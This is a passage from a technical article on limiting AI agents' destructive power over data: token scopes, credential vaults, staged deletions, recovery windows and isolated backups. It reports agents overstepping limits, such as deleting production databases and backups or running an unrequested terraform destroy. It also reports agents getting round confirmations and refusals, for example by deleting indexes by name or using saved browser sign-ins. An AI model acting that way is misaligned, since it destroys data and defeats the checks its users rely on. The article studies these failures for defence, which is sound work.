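The symbol $\cap$ means that an operation must be in both sets. If the manager can read and delete but the ceiling allows only reading, her agent can only read. Even a generous ceiling can't give the agent more permissions than the manager has. Snowflake applies the ceiling only while an agent is active, so it has to recognise when an agent is using the account. An agent that logged in with the manager's password through an ordinary program might look like the manager.

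### Railway's tokens, then and now

Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively root, meaning it can do everything. This was close to the truth for the token his agent found. Before the deletion, Railway's *Public API Reference* described personal tokens as having access to all of their owner's resources and team tokens as having access to all of a team's. *Empty Pockets*, an article on The Daily WTF, a site that collects examples of bad software, reported that Railway's token screen had no warning about the token's power and no option to limit it. Its writer had tried the screen by creating a project token, a narrower type, so the screen apparently did little to explain the difference.

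Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, lists four types of credential. The table compares them with a token for Flagship, a service from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare.

| Credential | Where it works | Operations | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway account token | Everything its owner can access | Everything its owner can do | No expiry listed |
| Railway workspace token | One workspace | No separate limit listed | No expiry listed |
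| Railway project token | One environment in one project | No separate limit listed | No expiry listed |
| Railway OAuth token | Workspaces or projects the user selects | Viewer, member or admin level | One hour, renewable |
| Cloudflare Flagship token | Whole account or one app | Evaluate, read or write | Optional time limit |

OAuth is a standard that lets a user approve an application's access on a consent page, so the application never handles the user's password. According to Railway's *Scopes and user consent*, the access level an application requests is a maximum. If it requests admin access and the user is only a member, the token it receives works at member level.

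These token types would have helped PocketOS less than they appear to in the table. Crane needed to manage domains for a live product, so a suitable project token would probably have had to work in production. Railway lists no way to restrict such a token to domain operations, so the token could presumably have deleted production volumes too. A project token for staging would have protected the volume only if the agent hadn't also found a broader token.

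The creator of a Cloudflare Flagship token can give it read access to a single app and can also restrict it to certain network addresses, so that a stolen copy wouldn't work from elsewhere, though an agent on the company's own computer would still have an approved address. Flagship has only three permissions, so the one for writing probably covers both changing and deleting, as Cassandra's `MODIFY` does.

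Railway now advises agents to "choose the narrowest token that does the job". The advice is sound, but several things can undermine it:

- A narrow token may not work. In the forum thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a customer called jjao had used a workspace token, and the reply was that the task needed an account token. People who have had this experience may start with the broadest token next time.
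- Old tokens can keep old permissions. Railway's *Access groups* describes a feature that limits which projects each member can see, but turning it on doesn't reduce what an existing workspace token can access.
- An hour's lifetime can last much longer in practice. An application can ask for a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without the user. If the user withdraws consent, the refresh token stops working immediately, but an access token already in use can last up to another hour. Railway cancels a deleted API token at once.
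- Logging in can leave a new credential behind. Railway recommends its command-line program for agents on a user's computer, and the login stores a session there. That session belongs in the inventory.

Railway's *Guardrails* lists three rules that workspace administrators can set for all members. They restrict generating web addresses, opening public network connections and deploying code from unapproved sources, but none restricts deletion.

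Refusals also need clear wording, because agents often look for another identity after being refused. When a token lacks permission, Railway returns the message "Not Authorized" with the code `INTERNAL_SERVER_ERROR` and a status that normally means success. An agent could take this for a temporary fault and keep trying, perhaps with a different token. Adding an instruction to ask the user might prevent this, though nobody appears to have tested it.

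### Keeping the secret away from the model

An agent can also work without holding any credentials. A separate service, often called a vault, stores them. The agent writes a request that names a *connector*, such as `github`, but contains no credential. The vault looks up the credential for that connector, checks that the request is going to the right address, adds the credential and sends the request on. The agent receives only the reply.

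If a user pastes a token into a conversation, copies can end up in the history, logs, error messages and any code the agent writes. Storing the token in a vault keeps it out of all of these. The agent also can't send the token to another website or use it through a different program, because it never has the token.

Kenney and colleagues evaluated this design on 27 September 2026 with a vault made by their own employer, Corvic AI. They ran code in the isolated environment the platform's agents use and looked for the secret everywhere they could think of. It wasn't in any of the 20 environment variables or at any of 12 common file locations. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and no credential came back. A request to GitHub succeeded without a GitHub token in the code, while a request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of a credential, so the vault wasn't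 attaching the GitHub token to every request. The two metadata addresses that could have issued a cloud credential didn't respond.

All 16 checks gave the expected result. The successful GitHub request matters because a broken network connection would also have kept the secret from leaking. But 16 checks by the vendor's own staff are a functional test and can't establish how often the vault would fail. The staff didn't test redirects, in which a website forwards a request to another address, or an attacker who controls the approved destination. They also ran fixed checks rather than testing an agent that was stuck on a task and looking for a workaround.

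One connector didn't work because the service behind it required the key in the web address, and the vault had put it in a header, a separate field of the request. Nothing leaked, but a failure like this might lead a programmer to paste the key into a file "just for now". The agent could then bypass the vault, as it could if an old copy of a token were left in a file. A vault also puts many secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues mention that in 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there.

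A vault's main limitation is that it controls who holds a credential but not what the credential permits. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a vault, the agent could still have sent the request to delete the volume through the Railway connector, and the vault would have attached the token because the destination was correct. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their risk ratings, which use a scale up to 25. They estimate that a vault lowers the risk of a secret in a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowers the risk of an overly powerful connector only from 20 to 15. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but it makes sense that a vault would reduce the first risk more than the second.

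They recommend checking each request against fixed rules before the vault attaches the secret. For Railway's API, a rule would have to interpret the text of the request and allow only named operations, such as those for domains. Railway's tokens don't limit which operations an agent can perform, but this rule would do so for PocketOS, as long as the agent could not get a token another way.

An agent that clears out expired test data needs a credential that allows deletion in staging, so it can still delete the wrong records there, even if the credential is scoped as narrowly as possible and stored securely.

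## Designing a delete operation: preview, confirmation and delay

If the rental company's nightly cleanup agent deletes something it shouldn't, whether the company loses data depends on how the delete operation works. Many services delete as soon as they receive one valid request, as Railway's API did with volumes until late April 2026. *Delete a volume*, a page in the cloud provider Akamai's API reference, describes a deletion that takes one command with the volume's number and can't be undone.

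The request that Abdelwahab reproduces from the PocketOS incident did everything in one call. A staged deletion spreads the same work over several requests. A hosting service could offer these three:

```
POST /volumes/3d2c42fb/deletion-requests
POST /deletion-requests/71/approve
POST /deletion-requests/71/cancel
```

| Request | Who can send it | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| Open a deletion request | The agent | Changes nothing, and returns a preview and the number 71 |
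| Approve | A person with a separate sign-in | Disconnects the volume but keeps its data for a week |
| Cancel | The agent or a person, during that week | Reconnects the volume |

If nobody cancels, the service erases the data at the end of the week. No request erases data immediately, so an agent with a token for this API can start a deletion but can't finish one. The nightly cleanup would need somebody's approval every night, so the company could waive the approval in staging and keep the delay.

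### The preview

A useful preview shows the facts that would make a person stop: the environment, the size of the data, the time of the last write, the programs that use the data, and anything else that would be deleted with it, such as backups. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, the volume that the Railway customer deleted by mistake was called `postgres-volume-vnwG`. That name doesn't indicate whether the data is live, but the volume's size and the time of its last write probably would have.

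When the operation deletes rows from a table, the preview can show a count and a few example rows. If a nightly cleanup usually matches about forty bookings and tonight matches nine thousand, it is probably running in the wrong database.

The service has to compute the preview from its own records. An agent that has mistaken a production volume for a staging volume will make the same mistake in its summary, and a person who reads only that summary has no way to notice.

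Data can also change between the preview and the deletion. A request to delete "test bookings older than 30 days" may match different rows by the time someone approves it. The service can avoid this by saving the booking IDs from the preview and deleting only those. For a single resource, it can save a version number and cancel the deletion if the number has changed.

### Rehearsing a deletion in a transaction

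Some databases can produce an exact preview by carrying out the deletion and taking it back. They do this with a transaction, a group of statements that the database applies together or not at all. Until the program commits the transaction, it can cancel everything with `ROLLBACK`:

```
BEGIN;
DROP TABLE orders;
ROLLBACK;
```

If a script drops a table inside a transaction and then runs `ROLLBACK`, the table survives on PostgreSQL but not on MySQL. MySQL's `DROP TABLE` first commits any open transaction and then takes effect immediately, so `ROLLBACK` has nothing left to cancel. Kaya and colleagues included this sequence among their scripted mistakes, and the orders were lost on MySQL and MariaDB but kept on PostgreSQL and SQLite. Of the 21 mistakes they could compare across engines, only this one had a different outcome when nobody had prepared a backup. When the script deleted rows instead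 of dropping the table, all four engines restored them.

A tool can therefore rehearse a row deletion on any of the four and report how many rows it would remove. Rehearsing a table deletion on MySQL destroys the table, which might surprise a developer who learned on PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL can't rehearse every deletion either, since `DROP DATABASE` can't run inside a transaction. A rehearsal also locks the rows it touches, so on a busy system the booking page may have to wait.

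None of this helps after a commit. Database programs usually commit each statement immediately unless a transaction is open, so an agent that sends a bare `DROP TABLE` can't roll it back on either engine.

### Confirmations that an agent can complete alone

Many delete operations ask for a confirmation that was designed to slow down a person. An agent can often supply it without anyone's help.

| Confirmation | What lets the agent complete it alone |
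|---|---|
| A flag such as `--force` or `confirm=true` | Documentation or an error message that mentions the flag |
| Typing the resource's name | A list of resources |
| Sending back a code from the preview | The preview |
| A prompt in the agent's own program | A setting that approves prompts automatically |
| A button in a web dashboard | A browser that is still signed in |
| A link sent by email | Access to the mailbox |
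| Approval on a person's phone | Access to the phone or its account |

The designs in the first three rows don't protect against an agent that is confident and wrong. Elasticsearch's refusal of wildcard deletions works like a request to type the names. In 12 of the 13 trials where it refused one, the agent then deleted the same staging indexes by name. Even small models had no trouble supplying the names. However, the task was to clean up staging, so the trials don't show that agents override protection for data they should leave alone.

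These confirmations still have some uses. Requiring a code from the preview guarantees that the preview is in the model's input before the deletion, and a preview that states the consequence may make some models stop. A typed name can catch a wrong ID, since the service can reject a request that gives the ID of a production volume but the name of a staging volume.

The confirmations in the other rows involve a person only if the agent can't use the same channel. In the replications of the Australian health portal incident, models readily used a browser's saved sign-in, and they could presumably use one to press a dashboard's delete button. An assistant that manages its user's email can open a confirmation link. Before relying on any of these confirmations, a builder should check them against the inventory of credentials the agent can reach.

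### What a person's approval prevents

In tests by Wang and colleagues, none of the five models caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm actions and approved only those the task had asked for. Each model had 27 such sessions, normally three per setup, so the result rests on roughly nine test setups. The paper doesn't name those setups, so the result isn't a success rate for database deletions.

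The simulated user was more reliable than a real one because it considered every request and applied its rule correctly each time. Its rule would still give little protection when the task itself calls for the harmful step. Wang and colleagues found that the task's request, or the pressure in it, was a cause in 63 of the 208 harmful sessions they rewound.

Confirmation can also leave work unfinished. The table compares completed tasks with and without it.

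| Model | No defence | With confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 94 of 234 | 7 of 27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 143 of 250 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 154 of 234 | 21 of 27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 120 of 234 | 21 of 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 134 of 234 | 22 of 27 |

The columns cover different replications, so the higher rates for four of the models don't mean that confirmation helped them work. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.6-luna's rate dropped from 40% to 26% because it waited at the prompt or the user declined a step the task needed.

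A common objection is that people approve requests without reading them, but the evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with users' own approvals is consistent with the objection, but it measured harm, not whether users read the requests. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware report claims that many new programmers set their agents to confirm everything automatically. If so, those programmers never see the prompt, but this is one person's impression.

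The objection is plausible, and it applies most to frequent prompts that give little information. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in a thousand would do serious damage. Its user sees a dangerous request about once every 20 working days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. If the company requires approval only for production deletions, the same person might see two requests a week, each with a preview showing the environment and the last write. Those requests should get more attention, though how much more is a guess. The form can also ask the approver to enter a number from the preview, such as the row count, so that they have to look at it at least briefly. Some wrong approvals will still get through, so an approved deletion also needs a delay.

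### Tying an approval to one deletion

After a person has read the preview and approved, the approval must not turn into permission for something else on its way to the service. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. Its examples involve draining a node, which means taking one machine in a group out of service, but deletions can fail in the same ways.

| Failure | Example in a deletion | Protection |
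|---|---|---|
| Swapped target | The agent has approval for a staging volume and sends the ID of a production volume | The approval names the exact operation, target and arguments |
| Concurrent reuse | Two tasks use one approval to delete the 500 oldest bookings, and 1,000 disappear | A shared record marks the approval as used |
| Retry after a lost response | The agent deletes the oldest backup, gets no reply, tries again and deletes the next one | The approval stays used even if nobody knows the outcome |

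Repeating a deletion by ID is usually harmless because the volume is already gone. Repeating a request such as "delete the oldest backup" is dangerous because each repeat deletes a different backup. This is another reason for the service to save a list of IDs when it generates the preview.

In KedgeFlow, the agent has no credential for the system it is trying to change. It submits a proposal with fixed arguments. If the proposal passes a policy check, a trusted service signs a *grant*, a permission that specifies the action, target, arguments, caller and expiry time. The agent presents the grant to a gateway, which compares it with the request. If they match, the gateway marks the grant as used in a store that all gateways share, obtains a credential, checks that the policy still holds and sends the request. A grant can also include a condition for the target to check, such as an expected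 version number. If no reply arrives, the gateway records the outcome as unknown and leaves the grant marked as used. Somebody has to find out what happened before a new grant is issued.

The store must check and mark the grant in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two gateways could both read the grant as unused before either marked it. He and Yu tested this step by having up to 128 clients at a time compete for each grant. Of 6,560 attempts on 82 grants, 82 succeeded, one for each grant. When they sent 32 identical calls through the whole path at once, the target changed once. In another test, the target made the change but returned an error. The agent called again with a new request number and was refused. Requests whose target or arguments had been changed failed before using up the grant.

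These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how much damage it would prevent in practice. The tests ran on one workstation against a mock target, with scripts standing in for a language-model agent. When He and Yu deliberately gave the system a permissive policy, a harmful action went through with a valid grant. An agent that finds a direct credential, as the PocketOS agent did, can bypass the gateway.

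Separate approvals can also conflict. In one of He and Yu's examples, a service has three machines and needs two. Two agents each get permission to drain a different machine. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they would leave the service with one machine. Similarly, one person might approve deleting a volume while a colleague approves deleting its only copy. KedgeFlow doesn't yet prevent such conflicts.

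A small team can get the single-use property from an ordinary database. The program that carries out deletions first runs this statement:

```
UPDATE deletion_requests SET status = 'used'
WHERE id = 71 AND status = 'approved';
```

The program continues only if the statement changed the approved request's row. If two calls arrive together, only one can change the row, and the other stops because no approved request remains. For the successful call, the program takes the target from the saved request, so the agent can't replace it at this point. The agent's own account must not have permission to write to the table of requests, or it could approve its own requests.

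### Railway's 48-hour delay

A delay protects the data even when the preview, the agent and the approver have all failed. Before late April 2026, Railway delayed volume deletions only when they were made in its dashboard, as an employee confirmed in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a forum thread about the deletion of 13 April. The mid-April version of Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the API request would permanently delete the volume and its data. A person reading the documentation would see that warning, but the API didn't send it to the program making the request.

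Railway extended the delay to the API within days of the PocketOS deletion. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a script or an agent now "can't wipe out data in a single round-trip". The delay would have helped PocketOS, because Crane noticed the deletion within minutes. It doesn't stop an agent with the database's password from dropping every table, because that leaves the volume in place.

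Forum posts by Railway customers describe several problems that a delay can cause. Each post is one customer's report, and Railway may have fixed some of the problems since.

Users may not know how to restore a deleted volume. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer tried to reach the data by reattaching the volume. Railway's support bot replied that a deleted volume is frozen and should be restored through a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators. Because email is a separate channel, it alerts people to a deletion that an agent made on its own. But prabhuthedev03 (2026), in *Restore deleted PostgreSQL volume within 48-hour window*, reported that no email had arrived about 15 minutes after a production volume was deleted. Abdelwahab's post, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, also mentions an instant undo in the API. An agent can safely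 have access to this undo, because restoring a volume destroys nothing.

The reply to a delete request can also be misleading. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* describes a volume that a Railway customer had left behind after moving a database. Railway's command-line program reported the volume as deleted and the API returned `true`, but the volume was still there, probably because of the 48-hour delay. An agent that saw this might repeat the request or look for a more drastic one. A reply with the status "scheduled for deletion" and the time of the final erasure would be more accurate, and would let the agent's user see how long they have to reverse the deletion.

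Finally, retained data can count towards a customer's storage limits. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on the free plan couldn't redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted towards a limit, and asked for a way to force the deletion. But a force option in the API would again allow permanent deletion in a single call. It would be safer to exclude deleted data from the limit, or to let only a person force the deletion, through the dashboard.

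### Undo features inside databases

Some database engines have their own delay or snapshot, which protects tables that a volume's delay doesn't. Kaya and colleagues measured how much these features recovered after agents had done damage under the default identity. They had stored no recovery results for the agents' trials, so after seeing the first tables of results, they replayed the agents' statements on the two engines with a built-in undo and tried to restore the data.

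Cassandra lost protected records in 62 of 432 trials. By default, it takes a snapshot before a table is dropped or truncated, and restoring these snapshots recovered the records in all 62. Under the restricted role, there were another 21 losses, and the snapshots reversed all but one. An update caused the remaining loss, and Cassandra doesn't take snapshots before updates or row deletions.

ClickHouse, an analytics database, keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, and `UNDROP TABLE` can restore it during that time. It has no such feature for truncated tables or deleted rows. Recovery reduced the number of ClickHouse trials that lost data from 68 to 17. The 17 exclude one trial that also lost data but that the researchers couldn't replay exactly. ClickHouse had the highest loss of the nine engines before recovery, and afterwards only Cassandra had a lower one.

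The researchers tried to restore the data seconds after each mistake, which makes recovery look easier than it often would be, especially in ClickHouse, where the data can be restored for only eight minutes. That is long enough for a program that checks the result immediately or a person who is watching, but not for someone who leaves an agent running unattended. An agent can also skip the wait by adding `SYNC` to the statement.

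| Engine | What it can undo by default | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | Dropped and truncated tables | Deleted or updated rows |
| ClickHouse | Dropped tables, for 480 seconds | Truncated tables, deleted or updated rows |
| PostgreSQL | Row changes and most table deletions, before a commit | Anything after a commit |
| MySQL | Row changes, before a commit | Dropped tables, and anything after a commit |
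| Kafka | No undo for a deleted stream | Deleted streams |

A builder choosing between `TRUNCATE` and `DROP` for a cleanup tool should first check whether the data can be recovered afterwards. On ClickHouse, it can be recovered for a few minutes if the tool drops and recreates the table, but not if the tool truncates it. Cassandra keeps a snapshot when a table is emptied in one step, but not when its rows are deleted individually. The usual advice to prefer small deletions therefore has an exception when they add up to the whole table.

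### How long the recovery window has to be

The recovery window is the time between a deletion and the moment when nobody can undo it. It has to be longer than the time people take to notice the deletion plus the time they take to reverse it:

$$W > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{reverse}}$$

Suppose an agent deletes a volume on Friday at 17:00 and nobody notices until Monday at 09:00, 64 hours later. If the system waits 48 hours before erasing the data, the data is gone on Sunday at 17:00, 16 hours before anyone notices. Lenovo's *Protection against accidental volume deletion* describes a storage system that keeps deleted volumes for at least 12 hours by default, so the volume in this example might be erased on Saturday morning.

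| Window | Data recoverable until | Left when the team notices |
|---|---|---|
| 480 seconds | Friday 17:08 | Nothing |
| 12 hours | Saturday 05:00 | Nothing |
| 48 hours | Sunday 17:00 | Nothing |
| 72 hours | Monday 17:00 | 8 hours |
| 7 days | Next Friday 17:00 | 4 days and 8 hours |

If Monday is a public holiday, the team notices the deletion after 88 hours, so even a 72-hour delay is too short. A week is long enough for most weekends and holidays, but not for an archive that somebody opens once a quarter.

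How long it takes to reverse a deletion also matters. Crane was still waiting for an answer from Railway more than 30 hours after the PocketOS deletion. If recovery takes 30 hours of support work, a 48-hour window leaves customers only 18 hours to notice the deletion. If they can undo it themselves, they have nearly the full 48 hours.

A service can help people notice a mistaken deletion sooner by messaging everyone who uses the data, and messaging them again before the window closes. It should also disconnect the data as soon as the deletion starts, as Railway does when it freezes a volume. If programs could keep using the data until it was erased, everything would seem fine until it was too late to undo the mistake. Disconnecting the data early causes an outage, but the data is still there when somebody investigates.

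### What a delay can't undo

A recovery window protects against data loss but not against other kinds of harm. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University that studies data systems for agents, lists leaked private data and an unlawful filing alongside the loss of a production database. It also warns that the effects of an agent's action can spread before anyone detects them. Nobody can recall an email after the recipient has read it. Actions like these have to be delayed before they take effect. A mail tool, for example, can hold messages in an outbox for ten minutes so that somebody can stop them.

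Even a full recovery doesn't reverse what happened while the data was missing, such as the weekend that PocketOS's customers spent without their recent bookings.

Overwritten rows need different protection. If an agent sets every booking's price to zero, there is no deleted object to restore, and the old prices are gone unless the system keeps earlier versions. Before each update, a tool can save the old values in a table that the agent can't change. This takes extra storage, but it lets people reverse one bad update without undoing the changes others have made since.

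A delay can also conflict with a duty to erase data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased without undue delay. Companies generally have a month to act on such a request, so a delay of a few days should rarely be a problem. Keeping all deleted data for a year as a precaution would be much harder to justify. Contracts and other laws may set stricter limits.

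Sometimes data must be erased within less than a few days, such as when a customer's passport scan has been saved in the wrong folder. Disconnecting the data removes it from view at once, which may be enough. If it isn't, a person needs a way to erase it early. Only an account that the agent can't use should have permission to do this, because otherwise the agent could again destroy data in one call.

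## Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

Once a recovery window has closed, only a second copy can bring the data back. That copy helps only if the identity that destroyed the original can't destroy it too. PocketOS had backups, but the request that deleted its volume also made those backups inaccessible to the company.

The car rental company could copy its bookings into a table called `bookings_backup` in the same database. It could take a snapshot, a copy of the whole database at one moment, and keep it in the same cloud account. Or it could send a backup file to a different account whose credentials aren't on the agent's computer.

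| What happens | Copy in the same database or volume | Snapshot in the same account | Copy under a separate identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong update changes every booking | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The agent deletes the database or volume | Lost | Depends on the service | Survives |
| The agent finds a credential for the whole account | Lost | Lost | Survives |
| Somebody closes the account | Lost | Lost | Survives |
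| The agent finds the backup account's credential | Survives | Survives | Lost |

The last row assumes that the agent has no other powerful credential. In the second row, the result for a snapshot depends on the hosting company. DigitalOcean's *Backups Release Notes* record that deleting a rented server used to delete its backups. Since October 2023, the backups have remained available for four weeks after the server is deleted.

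Copies that update automatically are poor protection against a mistake. A replica is a second server that repeats every change within moments, including a deletion. By default, Valkey periodically saves its data to a snapshot file, and Kaya and colleagues found that `FLUSHALL` immediately replaced that file with an empty one. After `FLUSHDB`, the old snapshot lasted only until the next save.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion of February 2026

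In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, DataTalks.Club founder Alexey Grigorev describes how an agent deleted the club's course platform while he was working on something else. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev ran it on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a state file.

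He was moving a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS with Claude Code. The agent advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate. He added it to the course platform's Terraform setup instead, which he thought would save $5 to $10 a month.

On the evening of Thursday 26 February, Grigorev started the deployment from a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line program.

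Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because that would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates through AWS. This sounded reasonable to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates. But the state file now listed the course platform, and at about 11 pm the command removed the platform's database, network and servers.

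The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, like Kaya and colleagues, calls this state file outdated. It was older than the file it replaced, but it was dangerous because it described production correctly. Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the old state file and a Terraform setup that both sites shared. Grigorev's inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because he knows Terraform well enough to teach it, as Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out.

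AWS had made an automatic snapshot of the database every night at 2 am. Grigorev looked for these snapshots and found none. The event log showed that AWS had made one that morning, but he couldn't open it. He paid for a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and support confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all of its snapshots. But AWS still had a snapshot that customers couldn't see. AWS staff restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and the recovered table of course answers had 1,943,200 rows.

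Grigorev doesn't say when AWS took that snapshot. If it was the 2 am one, any homework submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion would be missing, though he doesn't mention any loss. While he waited, he had to consider that the data might be gone for good. AWS's hidden copy survived because neither he nor his agent could have deleted it, but he hadn't known it existed.

### When one identity can delete both copies

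Jarmak argues that an identity boundary failed in the PocketOS deletion. Railway's permission system treated the database and its backups as resources that one token could reach, and the difference between them existed "only in the operator's mental model".

The PocketOS agent sent only one request, and Railway's servers removed the backups as a consequence. Her account wrongly treats deleting the backups as a second step that the agent could take without further permission. AWS also removed Grigorev's snapshots automatically. A separate permission for deleting backups would have helped in either case only if the service also checked it during the larger deletion. A builder therefore has to check both whether the agent can delete the backup directly and whether deleting the original automatically deletes the backup.

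Direct permission isn't the only way to reach a backup. Jarmak lists several indirect routes for an identity that isn't allowed to delete snapshots:

- It may be able to switch to a backup administrator's role.
- It may be able to edit the policy that says who can delete snapshots.
- It may be able to read an administrator's token from a store of secrets.
- It may be able to ask another service, one with broader permissions, to do the deletion.

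A list of the agent's tools wouldn't reveal any of these. To find them, a builder can start with the agent's identity, add every identity it can switch to or act through, and repeat this for each one added until the list stops growing. If $R$ is the resulting set and $D$ is the set of identities that can delete a backup, overwrite it or shorten the time the service keeps it, the backup is out of reach only if

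$$R \cap D = \varnothing$$

No identity may be in both sets. For the rental company, $R$ would include the release pipeline, because the agent can change code that the pipeline runs. If the pipeline's account can delete snapshots, the agent can delete them too.

Jarmak's direct evidence for this practice is two self-reported accounts from internet forums, and she says nobody has compared it with an alternative in a controlled study. This matters less than it would for a claim about how often agents delete backups, because a company can check whether one credential works on both copies by trying it on a disposable test backup.

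She also notes that agents with too little information make poor decisions. An agent may need to know when the last backup finished and whether the last test restore worked. It can read both from a monitoring page without permission to change the backups.

### Where Railway keeps backups now

The *Backups* page in Railway's current documentation still states that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. When the company launched the feature, *Volume Backups* included a question about how backups help after someone deletes a volume, and the answer began, "It doesn't".

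The timing has changed since April 2026. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays deleting the backups as well as the volume. The delay may not cover wiping, which empties a volume without deleting it. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after accidentally replacing a production volume. The reply offered a 48-hour grace period if the customer had deleted the volume, but apparently no recovery if they had wiped it.

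Shortly after the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer, document8n, asked about safer arrangements in a thread titled *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* A member of Railway's staff wrote in the thread that the company was separating backups from volumes so that a deletion couldn't remove both. Railway's documentation doesn't yet describe such a separation.

Railway doesn't publish where it stores the backups. When char-perc asked in *Backup security / reliability*, the accepted answer was that internal infrastructure would not be discussed publicly. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps off-site disaster copies for every customer. But on 14 April, ten days before the PocketOS deletion, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026) asked about such copies in *Volume accidentally overwritten* after losing three months of data, and Railway's support bot replied that it had no snapshots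 beyond those a customer sets up. The bot may have been wrong, or Railway may reserve the disaster copies for its own emergencies, but either way customers shouldn't count on them.

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends using three kinds of backup together:

| Kind | Where it is | What it can restore | Survives deletion of the volume or project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume backup | With the volume | The volume at a scheduled time, in the same project and environment | No |
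| Point-in-time recovery | A Railway storage bucket | The database at any moment in roughly the last four weeks | No, according to the guide |
| Database dump | Wherever the customer puts it | The database at the time of the dump, on any server | Yes, if it is off site |

PostgreSQL's `pg_dump` program can write a database's contents to a file, called a dump. The guide includes a script that makes a dump every night and uploads it to a storage bucket. It promises that this copy will survive anything that happens to the project, but its instructions tell the reader to create the bucket in the same project. The staff member in document8n's thread had warned against this because whatever takes down the project can take down the bucket too. The guide also mentions storage outside Railway, which is safer.

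### Why agents delete backup copies

Kaya and colleagues put `orders_backup`, a full copy of the orders, beside the original table in production. Under the default identity, agents permanently destroyed protected records in 392 trials. In 215 of those trials, they destroyed only the copy.

The agents lost 154 of the 215 copies in a tidying task. The user listed the tables that the application used, left out the backup, and told the agent to remove everything else. The agents did as asked, and on PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite they lost protected records in more than 80% of trials. They lost the other 61 copies when asked to free space on a nearly full disk, where dropping the large copy was the easiest solution.

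From inside the database, a good backup looks much like a forgotten table. It duplicates another table, takes up a lot of space, and gets no new records, and no program reads it until somebody needs it. The only evidence that somebody might need it is its name, and old projects often contain unwanted tables with similar names.

The user in these tasks presumably wanted the backup kept but didn't say so. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, study this kind of gap in agents that operate a computer's desktop. They argue that users can't list every condition an agent should respect, so the agent has to infer some. By slightly rewording harmless tasks, they got Claude Haiku 4.5 to do harm in up to 72.5% of the operating-system scenarios they started from. They searched for wordings that would cause trouble, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary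 requests.

The share of losses in the database study, 215 of 392, isn't a real-world rate either, since it mostly reflects how often the researchers ran those two tasks. But the conditions are ordinary. For example, restoring a backup on Railway leaves the previous volume in the project, disconnected from any service. *Backups* states that any newer backups remain on that old volume, though the PostgreSQL guide states that a restore removes them. For an agent asked to clean up unused volumes, the old volume would be an obvious candidate for deletion, and it might be the only place where those backups still exist.

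A restricted role protects this kind of copy fairly well. On the eight engines that had such a role, the number of trials in which agents lost only the backup fell from 175 to 7. On PostgreSQL, it fell from 38 to 1. The role protected the copy better than the original records because agents usually removed the copy as a whole table. If the copy has to stay in the same database, an administrator can make a different account its owner and give the agent no permissions on it.

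### An identity that can add backups but not delete them

The better arrangement is to move the copy to an account that the agent has no way into. For the rental company, the permissions might look like this:

| Identity | In production | In the backup account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its ordinary narrow tools | Can see when the last backup finished |
| Backup job | Can read all the data | Can add new files |
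| Restore test | Nothing | Can read files |
| Backup owner, a person | Nothing | Can change the schedule and how long files are kept |

The backup job holds credentials for both accounts, so an agent that can read the job's settings can use those credentials. Railway's script, for example, takes its storage credential from variables on a service in the project, where an agent with a broad Railway token could presumably read it. The guide also suggests adding a step to the script that deletes old dumps, which requires a credential that permits deletion. It would be safer to have the storage service delete old files under its own rule, so that the job never needs that permission.

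Permission to add files can also let an agent destroy backups, because in many storage services, uploading a file under an existing name replaces the old file. An agent could overwrite last night's backup with an empty file. *Versioning* protects against this by keeping a file's earlier contents whenever somebody replaces or deletes it, as long as the agent can't delete the earlier versions.

The backup account could instead fetch the data itself, using a credential that can only read production. Production then holds no credential for the backup account, so the agent can't find one there. The company has to open a connection into production, and it has to protect the read-only credential from theft because that credential gives access to every customer's data.

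If the company encrypts its backups with a key it manages, whoever can destroy the key can make every backup unreadable without touching the files. The key belongs in the backup account, under the same restrictions as the files.

### Storage that refuses early deletion

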